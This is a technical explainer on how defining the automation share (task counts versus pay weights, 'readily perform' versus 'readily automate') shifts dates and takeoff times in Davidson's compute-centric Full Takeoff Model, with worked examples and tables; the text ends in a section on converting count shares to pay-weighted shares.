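# How the definition of "share of tasks automated" changes the results of compute-based AI takeoff models

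## What the models calculate and where the automation share enters

A compute-based takeoff model is a computer simulation that forecasts how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will go from doing a modest part of the economy's mental work to doing all of it, a transition researchers call "takeoff". The main input is the computation developers use to train AI systems. The model converts growth in that computation into a rising percentage of tasks that AI can do. It then uses that percentage to calculate when AI starts to matter for the economy, how long full automation takes after that, and when economic growth speeds up.

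The automation share is the fraction of cognitive tasks that count as automated under a stated definition. That definition has to specify what a task is, how much weight each task gets, and what AI must be able to do for a task to count as automated. Two people who agree on what every existing AI system can do, and who run the same simulation, can still report different takeoff dates because they define the share differently.

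The approach grew out of the "biological anchors" framework, in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and when developers would have that much. Cotra's framework modeled only this endpoint, so Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added a starting point, when AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and simulated what happens between the two with the Full Takeoff Model (FTM). The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can enter other parameters. A later growth model, *GATE* (2025), also ties computing power to an expanding set of tasks, but Epoch AI explains that in GATE, extra computation used to run the AI adds tasks as well.

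People mostly use such a model to estimate the year the automation share reaches 20 percent (the 20 percent date), the number of years from a 20 percent share to a 100 percent share (takeoff time), and the year growth accelerates. Davidson's median takeoff time is about three years. He admits that 20 percent is a fairly arbitrary starting point. With a 5 percent starting point, a single success such as automated driving could begin the takeoff period, and by 50 percent AI may already have transformed the economy.

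The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind Davidson's summary, measures takeoff in growth as the number of years between world output growing at 5 percent a year and growing at 20 percent. The recent rate is about 3 percent, and 2006 was the last single year above 5. A rebound from a war or a disaster does not count. "The year growth accelerates" is therefore most naturally read as the first year above 5 percent. Davidson trusts growth forecasts less than capability forecasts because they need further assumptions about regulation, physical equipment and the labour of fitting AI into firms.

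### Effective compute

Computer scientists count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A plain count of FLOP misses something, because algorithms improve and developers can later train the same system with fewer operations. So Davidson multiplies three quantities:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

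The last two factors give the number of operations the chips perform. "Software" is a multiplier that equals 1 for the algorithms of 2020. If developers can now train a system with half the operations it would have taken in 2020, the multiplier is 2. The product is measured in FLOP at 2020 algorithms, meaning the number of operations it would have taken to train the same system in 2020.

The *Takeoff speeds report* mentions a chip that rents for $1 an hour and performs about 1e14 (a 1 followed by 14 zeros) floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. That comes to 3.6e17 FLOP per dollar, so $100 million buys 3.6e25 FLOP. If software is ten times as efficient as in 2020, which is Davidson's illustration for 2025, effective compute is 3.6e26 FLOP.

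Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. In one example from the same document, spending grows at 30 percent, FLOP per dollar at 40 and software at 40, so effective compute grows at 110 percent. These are instantaneous rates, so 110 percent means growth by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, each year. Dividing 1.1 by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, converts the rate to 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) per year. At that rate, effective compute takes about 12.6 years to grow by a factor of a million, or 6 OOMs.

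The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to reach 100 percent of tasks than to reach 20 percent. In the simplest model, takeoff time is this gap, in OOMs, divided by the speed of crossing it, in OOMs per year. Davidson's toy version has a gap of 4 OOMs and a speed of 0.5 OOMs per year, so takeoff takes eight years. The FTM replaces the constant speed with one that changes as investors spend more and as AI takes over some of the research.

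Davidson makes the strong assumption that some amount of computation would have been enough to train an AI able to do every cognitive task with the ideas of 2020, provided that experts had two to five years to experiment with it. Better algorithms only reduce the amount of computation needed. The framework does not model training data separately, and it does not allow for a capability that no amount of computation could have produced with 2020 ideas.

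### From compute to a share

At each step of simulated time the FTM calculates the effective compute in the largest training run so far and reads off the share of tasks that AI can perform. In Davidson's best guess, 1e32 FLOP corresponds to 20 percent and 1e36 to 100 percent. For every other percentage the model extrapolates, by a method that the *Takeoff speeds report* calls "pretty hacky". (A reader of that document will also meet 20 percent at 1e31 and 50 percent at 1e34. Those figures only illustrate the idea.)

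The robotics researcher Hans Moravec once pictured human abilities as a landscape in a flood, with arithmetic and chess on the low ground, art and science on the peaks, and the water level as the ability of machines. In Davidson's version, effective compute sets the water level, and the automation share is the fraction of land under water. He says each region's area should be proportional to the economic value of that work in 2020. A different weighting would change the areas but not the heights, so the same effective compute would give a different automation share.

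The fixed point at 1e36 is Cotra's central estimate for an AI that transforms the economy, 1e35, plus one OOM because doing every cognitive task is harder. The fixed point at 1e32 is 4 OOMs lower, a gap Davidson estimated from weak, conflicting evidence. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as big as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about 5 OOMs. The relation between brain size and IQ in people suggests about 2. The gap exceeds 5 OOMs if the last tasks require training on problems that take months to think through, while the early ones need only seconds of thought. It is smaller if firms find it hard to hand over only part of a job. Davidson settled on 4 OOMs but finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

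This is thin evidence for a parameter that the *Takeoff speeds report* ranks second only to the compute needed for full automation among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. The estimate of 1e32 also depends on how Davidson defined the 20 percent. He was estimating the compute needed for AI that can take over work worth 20 percent of pay without much reorganising, so the number may not be right for 20 percent of something else.

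### Tasks, pay and the word "readily"

In the notes that Open Philanthropy published with Davidson's summary, a cognitive task is any part of the workflow that a person could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much other work. A plumber performs cognitive tasks when looking at a leak, picking a plan and deciding second by second what to do next. Only the purely physical part of the job is excluded.

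Tasks such as writing a poem, giving medical advice or proofreading a document break down into smaller tasks, which break down further. The *Takeoff speeds report* specifies in a footnote that its tasks are the lowest-level subtasks. Davidson chose this level for convenience, because AI can either do a lowest-level subtask or it cannot, which avoids the question of how to treat tasks that AI can partly perform.

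The pay weight of a task is the money that people earn while doing it, as a fraction of all the money that people earn, in 2020:

weight of task T = (sum over all people of dollars earned doing T) ÷ (sum over all people of dollars earned)

For each person, the dollars earned doing T are the hours spent on T times hourly pay. A clerk on $20 an hour who proofreads for ten hours adds $200 to the numerator for proofreading, and so does a lawyer on $200 an hour who proofreads for one. A task can have a large weight because many people do it at low pay or because a few people do it at high pay, and readers can't tell which from the weight alone.

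The formula's denominator includes all earnings, even pay for physical work such as lifting and carrying, so the weights of the cognitive tasks alone would add up to less than 100 percent. The weights must be rescaled if the share is to reach 100 percent, and the document allows this because it introduces the formula as a proportionality. In rough calculations, Davidson skips this step. He takes world output as $100 trillion, says about half goes to labour, and concludes that automating 20 percent of tasks is worth about $10 trillion a year, noting that this is a little high because many tasks have a physical part.

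Next comes the standard that AI has to meet. Davidson counts a task only if AI can "readily" perform it, and the word stands for two conditions:

1. It would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and the changes to workflow that AI needs in order to perform the task in practice.
2. Organisations could make those changes within one year if they made it one of their priorities.

The definition therefore excludes an AI system that could do the job only after a decade of restructuring, with people preparing its inputs throughout, but includes one that could do the job within a year, even if no firm has bought it. Both conditions concern what would happen if organisations tried to use the system, and both affect the size of the effective FLOP gap. Weak AI tends to need the most reorganisation around it, so the one-year limit brings the compute needed for 20 percent automation closer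 to that needed for 100 percent. Davidson says he narrowed his estimate of the gap partly for this reason.

AI can "readily perform" a task even if there is only enough computing power to run one copy of the system. It can "readily automate" the task only if there is also enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone doing it. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks in a world with only enough chips to run it once. The share of tasks that AI can readily perform is then 50 percent, and the share it can readily automate is close to zero. Similarly, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated email only when it could write more than a billion equally good emails a day. The number of copies needed to automate a task can also rise. For example, if AI takes over email and the people who wrote it move into programming,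 it takes more copies to replace everyone who programs.

The FTM's headline results, including the 20 percent date and takeoff time, use the "readily automate" standard. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, the choice between the two standards changes the results by less than a year in most cases. On Davidson's best-guess figures, by the time anyone can train an AI that does every cognitive task, the world's chips could run about ten trillion copies of it. The choice matters more if such an AI needs very little training compute, because it would then arrive before there were enough chips to run many copies.

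Neither standard includes a price. Davidson leaves it out, arguing that running a computation the size of a human brain already cost about $10 an hour on rented chips and that the figure was falling. He allows that AI may at first perform a valuable task only at great expense, in which case it would be better to track when automation becomes profitable. He also acknowledges other weaknesses. The share comes from a growth model, and nobody can currently measure it directly. The economy keeps acquiring new tasks that a list from 2020 leaves out. The FTM also ignores the possibility that whether AI can do one task depends on whether it already does the neighbouring ones.

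### Four points of entry

The automation share enters the FTM's calculations at four places, and using a different number for it can distort the results in a different way at each one.

The calculation starts with two curves that convert compute into a share of tasks automated. In the diagram in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the largest training run determines one level of automation for goods and services and another for research and development (R&D). Davidson sets the requirements for R&D somewhat lower, so AI able to automate 20 percent of tasks in the general economy might already have automated, say, 40 percent of those in AI research. The weights also differ, because the R&D curve weights each task by its share of R&D. Any new definition of the automation share has to be applied to both curves.

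From there the share passes into the production equations. The FTM has three, for goods and services, for hardware research and for software research. Each combines capital, human labour, effective compute and a level of automation into an amount of output. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified version for software research:

research input = L^(1 − f) × C^f

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI does. Research input grows at (1 − f) times the growth rate of L plus f times the growth rate of C. If C grows at 100 percent a year and f is 0.25, AI adds 25 percentage points to that growth, which equals the rate at which Davidson expects human spending on software research to grow once investors take notice. So AI begins to matter as much to research as people do when its share reaches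 about a quarter.

The f in that equation is an exponent, and it coincides with the pay-weighted share only because of how Davidson set the model up. In the model each task receives an equal fraction of what the economy pays out, so that counting tasks and weighting them by pay come to the same thing. Real tasks have no such property. (A footnote gives the year of this equality as 2021, where the definition has 2020, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* speaks of shares of output in 2020 where the definition has pay. The differences are probably small, but a person reconstructing the weights has to pick one.)

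Total output depends on the share in a similar way. If AI takes over a fraction x of tasks and only matches the output of the people it replaced, those people can move to the remaining tasks, and total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If AI does its tasks in unlimited quantity, output rises further, until the tasks that only people can do limit it. On Davidson's best guess about the strength of that bottleneck, the upper limit is a factor of 1/(1 − x)^3. The factor is therefore between 1.25 and 1.95 when x is 20 percent, between 2 and 8 when it is 50 percent, and between 4 and 64 when it is 75 percent. The full model also reserves a fixed fraction of tasks for machines and equipment, which puts a ceiling on output however many AIs are running. Because output rises more steeply as x grows, a definition that puts x off by ten percentage points changes the result little when x is near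 zero and a great deal when x is near 100 percent.

These equations also form a feedback loop. A higher share means more research, which improves chips and algorithms. Those improvements increase effective compute, which raises the share again. In Davidson's simulations the loop shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, and a toy calculation in Open Philanthropy's notes gives the same factor. Here x is the fraction of the work that AI has yet to take over, which falls from 1 to 0. At a constant speed of 1, going from x = 0.8 to 0 takes 0.8 units of time. If progress speeds up as x shrinks, so that the speed is 1/x, it takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, which is shorter by a factor of 2.5. This factor depends on the starting value of x, and would be 4 if x started at 0.5.

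The automation share enters a third way, through thresholds and triggers. The thresholds of 20 and 100 percent only mark where the user reads the results, so moving them does not change the simulation. The trigger that does affect it is "wake up", Davidson's term for the moment when companies and governments grasp what AI is worth and start to spend accordingly. In the FTM, this happens when the automation share passes a set level. Growth in the labour and capital that go into hardware research then jumps from about 4 percent a year to about 17, growth in software research labour rises from about 20 percent to 25, and the fraction of the world's computing power in the largest training run begins to triple each year until it reaches a cap. If a definition makes the share pass that level two years sooner, the spending also rises two years sooner. The level is uncertain, since Davidson's main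 text gives 6 percent and one of the notes gives 3.

The share enters a fourth time when the modeller checks the simulation against present-day AI. Davidson ran the FTM 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters and rejected any set which implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy or more than 5 percent of R&D. Suppose that a draw puts full automation at 1e30 FLOP with a gap of 6 OOMs. The 20 percent mark then falls at 1e24, below the largest training run of 2022, which implies that AI could already do a fifth of all cognitive work. Davidson redraws the gap but keeps the draw for full automation, because Cotra had already adjusted those estimates for the evident limits of existing systems. The check lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

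Davidson bases the limit of 1 percent on AI revenue. At the time, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, while automating 1 percent of cognitive tasks should add about $500 billion. These figures imply that AI had automated between 0.02 and 0.2 percent of cognitive tasks. However, the share in the FTM covers what AI could readily do, whether or not customers have bought it. Revenue is therefore a safe guide to that share only if there is little AI could do that nobody has yet paid for.

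### A worked example with ten tasks

An example economy with ten cognitive tasks shows how changing the definition changes the dates. Effective compute is 1e31 FLOP in year 0 and grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so it is 10^(31 + t/2) FLOP in year t. AI can do task 1 from year 1, task 2 from year 2, and so on up to task 10 from year 10. The pay weights rise from 3 percent for task 1 to 20 percent for task 10.

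| Year | Effective compute (FLOP) | Task that AI can newly do | Pay weight of that task | Automation share by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1e31 | none | – | 0% |
| 1 | 3.2e31 | 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 1e32 | 2 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 3.2e32 | 3 | 7% | 30% |
| 4 | 1e33 | 4 | 8% | 40% |
| 5 | 3.2e33 | 5 | 9% | 50% |
| 6 | 1e34 | 6 | 10% | 60% |
| 7 | 3.2e34 | 7 | 11% | 70% |
| 8 | 1e35 | 8 | 13% | 80% |
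| 9 | 3.2e35 | 9 | 14% | 90% |
| 10 | 1e36 | 10 | 20% | 100% |

The simplest definition counts tasks and ignores pay, so each task adds ten percentage points. Automation reaches 20 percent in year 2 and 100 percent in year 10, giving a takeoff time of eight years. This matches Davidson's toy case, where automation reaches 20 percent at 1e32 and 100 percent at 1e36. Crossing that gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) at half an OOM a year also takes eight years.

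This simplified example assumes that compute grows at the same pace regardless of what AI can do, so automation does not feed back into research and there is no "wake up". It also assumes there are always enough chips to run the copies, so "readily perform" and "readily automate" mean the same thing here. For now, AI can do either all of a task or none of it. The example does not yet connect tasks to output, so it gives a 20 percent date and a takeoff time but no year in which growth accelerates.

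The order of the pay weights is also an assumption. Here AI automates the best-paid tasks last, and the tenth task alone accounts for a fifth of all pay. If AI automated the best-paid tasks first, the shares by count would be the same, but the pay weights would be in reverse order.

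## Deciding what stays fixed when the definition changes

Each task in the ten-task example has a threshold, the effective compute at which AI can first do it. The threshold is 3.2e31 FLOP for task 1 and 1e36 FLOP for task 10. These thresholds stay fixed when the definition of the automation share changes. The definition only affects how much the share rises when compute passes each threshold. If the modeller counts tasks, the share rises by 10 percentage points for every task, but if the modeller weights tasks by pay, it rises by 3 points for task 1 and 20 for task 10.

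Relabelling means redefining the reported share without changing the model's simulated world, so in each simulated year the training runs are as large as before and AI can do the same tasks. The modeller keeps every threshold, redraws the curve from compute to the share, and reads off the milestone dates again. Refitting means changing the model's parameters or equations to suit the new definition. This also changes the simulated history, so the new takeoff time reflects both a different definition and a different forecast.

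Users of the FTM can easily refit by accident, because they never enter thresholds task by task. They enter the compute needed for 100 percent and the effective FLOP gap, which together put 20 percent at 1e32 in Davidson's best guess. Suppose a user switches from counting tasks to weighting them by pay and leaves both inputs unchanged. In the example, AI trained with 1e32 FLOP can do tasks 1 and 2, which together carry 8 percent of pay. The unchanged inputs now imply that the same AI can do work worth 20 percent of pay, two and a half times as much, although the user meant only to change the units.

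To relabel correctly, the user keeps the parameters fixed and works out what the old share is when the new one reaches 20 percent. The FTM weights tasks by pay. In the example, the pay-weighted share is 8 percent when AI has automated 20 percent of tasks by count, so a user who wants the date of that 20 percent looks up the year in which the model's share passes 8 percent. This conversion requires knowing the order in which AI automates tasks and what each one pays. The FTM contains no list of tasks, so the user has to find this information elsewhere.

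A user can check for accidental refitting by confirming that new task weights leave the date of full automation unchanged. A share of 100 percent means that AI can do every task, and this happens on the same date under any weighting that gives every task some weight. New weights can therefore move the 20 percent date, and takeoff time with it, but a change in the 100 percent date means the user has refitted the model.

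The same distinction affects a test that a reviewer of the draft proposes in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer would define the share with pay weights from 2000 or 2010 and check whether the model predicts similar dynamics. Under pure relabelling, the dynamics would be identical by construction, so the test is informative only if the modeller also re-estimates the thresholds and production equations with the old weights.

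### How much an order of magnitude is worth

At a constant 0.5 OOMs a year, each OOM that relabelling adds to the 20 percent threshold shortens takeoff by two years. Raising the threshold from 1e32 to 1e33 would shrink the gap from 4 OOMs to 3 and cut takeoff from eight years to six, while lowering it to 1e31 would lengthen takeoff to ten years.

The figure of 0.5 is an average. Davidson expected the largest training run to grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, while developers could still raise the fraction of the world's AI chips they put into a single run, and by about 0.4 once that fraction stopped rising. An OOM takes about 1.4 years at the faster rate and 2.5 years at the slower one. A short gap falls mostly within the fast period, which is why he thought crossing a gap of 2 OOMs would take only two to three years.

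The full simulation gave different numbers in 2023. With human investment alone, the FTM took about 12 years to cross the 4 OOMs. This is slower than the simple calculation because the FTM includes further obstacles, such as the delay between designing a better chip and producing it. Adding automation cut the time to about 5 years. The median of Davidson's 10,000 random Monte Carlo runs was lower, at 2.9 years, partly because the median gap in those runs was only 3.3 OOMs and partly because some of them made AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

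Feedback changes how many years each OOM adds, as well as the total. The toy rule from the previous section, in which the rate of progress is inversely proportional to the work people still do, shows roughly how. Suppose the share of tasks automated rises by 20 percentage points with each OOM between 1e32 and 1e36, and each OOM would take three years without automation.

| Part of the gap (FLOP) | Years without automation | Years with feedback |
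|---|---|---|
| 1e32 to 1e33 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 1e33 to 1e34 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1e34 to 1e35 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 1e35 to 1e36 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12 | 4.8 |

The totals are close to the FTM's 12 and 5 years, though these figures are not outputs of that model. The first OOM accounts for a quarter of takeoff without automation and 44 percent of it with feedback. Moving the 20 percent threshold up to 1e33 therefore cuts takeoff with feedback from 4.8 years to 2.7. Feedback shortens takeoff and also makes its length proportionally more sensitive to where a definition puts the 20 percent threshold.

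### The share that drives the simulation

Once automation feeds back into research, the modeller has to decide which share to use in the feedback. Suppose that, in the ten-task example, automating each new task takes one year multiplied by the fraction of work that people still do. If takeoff time is defined by count, from task 2 to task 10, it still depends on whether that fraction is measured by pay or by number of tasks.

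| Share that drives progress | AI can do task 2 | AI can do task 10 | Takeoff time by count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-weighted | year 2.0 | year 6.8 | 4.8 years |
| By count | year 1.9 | year 5.5 | 3.6 years |

Both rows use the same thresholds and the same definition of takeoff. The 1.2-year difference between them comes entirely from letting the task count drive research. If pay is the better measure of how much AI contributes, 4.8 years is the result of relabelling alone, and 3.6 years is the result of an accidental refit. The shift in the date of full automation, from year 6.8 to year 5.5, shows the error.

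The wake-up trigger has the same problem. In Davidson's main setting, investors wake up when the share passes 6 percent. In the original example, where compute grows at a constant speed, the share by count passes 6 percent in year 1, when automating the first task raises it to 10 percent. The pay-weighted share is 3 percent in year 1 and 8 percent in year 2. A user who switches between these definitions but leaves the trigger at 6 percent moves the investment boom by a year.

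To see how much that year matters, suppose compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year before wake-up and 0.7 after it. Full automation then comes in year 7.4 if investors respond to the count and in year 7.7 if they respond to pay, a difference of about three and a half months. The effect could be larger in the FTM, because earlier spending also lets AI help with research earlier.

Investors have no reason to care how a modeller defines the share. Davidson expected wake-up to come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue and from impressive demonstrations attracting outside money. On his rough figure of $50 trillion a year paid to labour, 6 percent is $3 trillion, which would plausibly get investors' attention. Six percent of tasks by count might be worth far less. It is best to keep wake-up at the same point in the simulation, whatever the value of the new share at that point, unless there is evidence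 that investors respond to something else.

### The whole economy and AI research

The 2023 results include one real case of relabelling. Davidson measured takeoff time twice on the same simulated runs, once for tasks in the general economy and once for tasks in hardware and software research.

| Percentile of runs | Takeoff, general economy (years) | Takeoff, AI research (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 |
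| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 |

The model assumes that AI research is easier to automate than the wider economy, although the table could be read as showing the opposite. Research tasks have somewhat lower thresholds, so AI passes 20 percent of them earlier, when people still do most of the research and progress is slower. In many runs, AI has already automated most research tasks by the time it can automate 20 percent of the economy. The median year for reaching 20 percent was 2036.7 in research and 2038.3 in the economy, but the medians for 100 percent were much closer together, at 2042.9 and 2043.3.

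Two forecasters could therefore report takeoffs of three years and of more than four while agreeing about everything that will happen. The relative gap is largest when takeoff is fast. The research figure is twice the economy figure at the 10th percentile but only 17 percent higher at the 90th. When Davidson ran the model with a much lower median requirement for full automation, about 1e31 FLOP, the medians were 1.7 years for the economy and 3.7 for research.

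Anyone who relabels Monte Carlo results has to subtract the dates within each run and then take the median. Subtracting the median dates instead gives 5.0 years for the economy, compared with 2.9 in the table. The figures differ because the run with the median 20 percent date is generally not the run with the median date of full automation, and because the takeoff figures leave out runs in which full automation comes after 2100.

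### Estimating the gap again

If a user can't convert the old share into the new one, they must refit the model by estimating the gap again for the new meaning of 20 percent. This requires returning to the evidence behind the 4 OOMs and checking whether each piece depends on the definition. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives each line of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | What it suggests about the gap | Weight |
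|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Upper limit only | 5 |
| Abilities of AI in 2022 | 20 percent needs more than 1e27 FLOP, probably more than 1e28 | 3 |
| Differences in difficulty between domains | About 5 OOMs, with 8 plausible | 4 |
| Gains from more compute within one domain | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Difficulty of handing over part of a job | Smaller gap | 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
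| Animal brain size | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Length of the problems used in training | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |

The *Takeoff speeds report* bases its estimate of the differences between domains on Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how GPT language models would score on standard tests as they grew. The models would pass 90 percent on the first test about 4 to 5 OOMs before they passed it on the last. Davidson reduces this to 3 OOMs to allow for more efficient training, then adds 2 because paid work varies more than a handful of language tests. He also compares two systems of about the same size. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about 2e23 FLOP to train, and the language model GPT-1 took about 1e19. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's and others only need training like GPT-1's, that alone could put them 4 OOMs apart.

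Neither comparison involves pay. Each measures how far apart easy and hard tasks lie, but not where in that range AI reaches 20 percent automation. Someone who changes the weights can therefore keep this evidence, but has to re-estimate the gap from the range.

The evidence from the board game Go depends more directly on the definition. About 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to AlphaGo's rating. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that crossing the whole human range would take 1 to 3 OOMs of training compute. But intermediate amateurs are rarely paid to play Go, and if the range starts just below professional level, crossing it takes only 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

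The brain-size argument has a similar weakness. Davidson estimates that a 10 percent larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would be associated with about 110 more. He treats a rise from IQ 45 to IQ 155 as enough to go from performing under 20 percent of economic tasks to performing nearly all of them. Making a model ten times as large takes about 100 times the training compute, which gives a gap of 2 OOMs. Starting at IQ 70 and ending at 125 would halve that gap. The choice between 45 and 70 is a judgement about which tasks make up the first 20 percent, so anyone who changes the definition has to reconsider it.

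*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that much of this evidence is the wrong kind. How quickly AI improves at Go shows little about how much harder one job is than another, and AI has long been far better than people in some domains while barely useful in others. The reviewer adds that several of the estimates are lower bounds, and that averaging them makes no sense because the largest is the binding one. I.Q. comparisons, for instance, ignore that a calculator can multiply numbers almost no person can.

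This criticism is mostly right, and it suggests that the gap is wider than 4 OOMs. However, the reviewer describes the gap as the distance between the easiest useful task and the hardest. In the ten-task example, that distance is 4.5 OOMs under any weights. The distance from 20 to 100 percent is shorter and changes with the weights, so a lower bound on the first distance is not a lower bound on the second. If the easiest tasks account for very little pay, AI may have covered much of the distance from the easiest task to the hardest before the pay-weighted share reaches 20 percent.

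A user who refits the gap should also reconsider the requirement for full automation, since the *Takeoff speeds report* links the two. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 2 to 3 OOMs if full automation needs only 1e30 FLOP, and 5 to 6 if it needs 1e38 or more.

### Why a wider gap can bring full automation forward

Suppose a user keeps full automation at 1e36 FLOP and widens the gap from 4 OOMs to 6, which puts 20 percent automation at 1e30. If compute grows at a constant rate, the end date does not change. In the ten-task example, compute reaches 1e36 in year 10 whatever happens at 1e30, so takeoff lasts four years longer only because it starts four years sooner.

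With feedback, the end date moves too. AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work arrives earlier, so it speeds up research and attracts money earlier, and training runs reach 1e36 sooner. Takeoff is still longer, because its start moves further than its end. In the FTM, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three, which implies that it delays the 20 percent date by about five.

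In the FTM, a faster takeoff means a later arrival if the requirement for full automation is fixed. People tend to assume the opposite, and *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* calls the result counterintuitive and asks for a warning wherever it comes up. Help from partial automation also softens the effect of higher requirements. When Davidson raised the compute for full automation from 1e33 to 1e39 and widened the gap from 3 OOMs to 6, the FTM's date moved from 2038 to 2050, while the date in Cotra's framework, which has no partial automation, moved from 2043 to 2062.

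These results hold only if the other parameters stay the same when the gap widens, and a critic of the model has shown how easily they might not. If takeoff is slow because AI is hard to fit into real work, the tasks left to people may also hold up research more than the model assumes, and firms may refuse to pay for AI that thinks at length. The critic widened the gap from 4 OOMs to 7, strengthened the bottleneck in research, and removed the option of compensating for a smaller training run with more computation at runtime. Full automation then came later, even though its training requirement was unchanged. The model produces a trade-off between a long takeoff and an early finish when one parameter changes at a time, but that trade-off may not exist in reality.

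Suppose a new definition puts 20 percent automation at a lower level of compute. If this is entered as a wider gap between 20 percent and full automation, the FTM's date for full automation will move earlier, as if AI had become useful sooner. But the definition has only changed which level of compute is labeled 20 percent, and AI can still do the same tasks at each level.

### What happens below 20 percent

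The same critic found a further problem in the FTM's code, which can make wake-up come earlier even when the modeller's estimate for the easy tasks hasn't changed. A modeller might decide that the hardest tasks need far more compute than expected, but that the first 20 percent are no harder than before. The obvious way to enter this is to raise the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 1e39 and widen the gap from 4 OOMs to 7, which keeps the requirement for 20 percent at 1e32. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier.

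The cause is how the code draws the rest of the curve. It divides the gap between 20 percent and full automation into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. It places 50 percent four steps below full automation, 10 percent 8.5 steps below, 5 percent 9.5 and zero 10.5, and joins the points with straight lines. Widening the gap therefore lengthens every step, including those below 20 percent.

| Automation share | Compute with a gap of 4 OOMs (FLOP) | Compute with a gap of 7 OOMs (FLOP) |
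|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7e30 | 3.2e29 |
| 6% (wake-up) | 4.9e30 | 5.0e29 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 | 3.2e30 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 50% | 5.2e33 | 1e35 |
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e39 |

The wake-up threshold falls by a factor of about ten. Before wake-up, effective compute in the original model grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), so it takes about two and a half years to grow tenfold. This matches the shift the critic found by running the model.

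When the critic rewrote the code to keep thresholds below 20 percent fixed, takeoff in this case lasted 11 years, up from about 8.6. The original code distorts the results in the other direction if the modeller leaves 20 percent at 1e32 and shrinks the gap almost to nothing. It then raises the lower thresholds towards 1e32, which delays wake-up by three years. Full automation comes a little over one year earlier, compared with 3.4 years earlier when the lower thresholds are fixed.

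The original design has some merit, because if tasks above 20 percent turn out to be close together in difficulty, tasks below it may well be too. The critic accepts this and does not claim that the rewritten curve is right. But the objection still holds against anyone who uses the gap to express a new definition. Changing the gap moves every threshold, including the trigger for the investment boom, except the two the user has chosen to hold fixed. A user who needs a differently shaped curve should edit the points one by one.

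### Which version of the results

The FTM has produced several sets of headline numbers, and a comparison between definitions is worthless if the two sides come from different versions.

| Version | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's summary, best-guess inputs | 2044 | about 5 years |
| Davidson's summary, Monte Carlo median | 2043 | 2.9 years |
| *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Monte Carlo median | 2045 | 3.6 years |
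| The website's best-guess preset | 2040 | about 3.5 years |

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years and the summary gives 2.9. Both come from a Monte Carlo analysis of nominally the same model, so they probably reflect different settings. The gap between 2044 and 2040 may arise because the website's preset appears to let developers trade a smaller training run for more computation when the AI is used. Davidson estimates that this option shortens his best-guess timeline by about five years. In the summary, switching from the economy to AI research raises the figure from 2.9 to 4.3 years. Comparing the 3.6 years for the economy with the summary's 4.3 for AI research would show only half of that effect.

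Davidson adjusted the FTM's output to allow for sudden jumps in ability and for delays that the model leaves out. His own median forecast was 3 years for the economy and 5 for AI research, with a 10% chance of more than 20 years for the economy.

These forecasts are out of date because the inputs grew much faster than he had assumed. A later rerun of the FTM used Epoch AI's newer measurements, in which effective compute grew about 12-fold a year. That change alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. A second change lowered the requirement for full automation from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32 FLOP, to match an assumption that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. With both changes, the date became late 2028.

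Lowering the requirement was a deliberate refit, since it expressed a new belief about what AI can do at a given level of compute. The faster growth also matters for relabelling. At a factor of 12 a year, compute rises by about 1.1 OOMs annually, so before any feedback, moving the starting threshold by one OOM shifts the date it is reached by about 11 months, compared with two years in the simple calculation from 2023.

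## Switching from task counts to wage weights

The FTM weights tasks by pay, but many published measurements of what AI can do count tasks or projects. Anyone who compares such a measurement with the model, or uses one as an input, has to convert it to a pay-weighted share.

Both shares start from the same thresholds. For a training run of C FLOP:

count share = (number of tasks with thresholds up to C) ÷ (number of all tasks)

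pay-weighted share = (money people earn doing tasks with thresholds up to C) ÷ (money people earn doing all cognitive tasks)

Dividing the second by the first gives a conversion factor:

pay-weighted share = count share × (average earnings per task among tasks AI can do ÷ average earnings per task overall)

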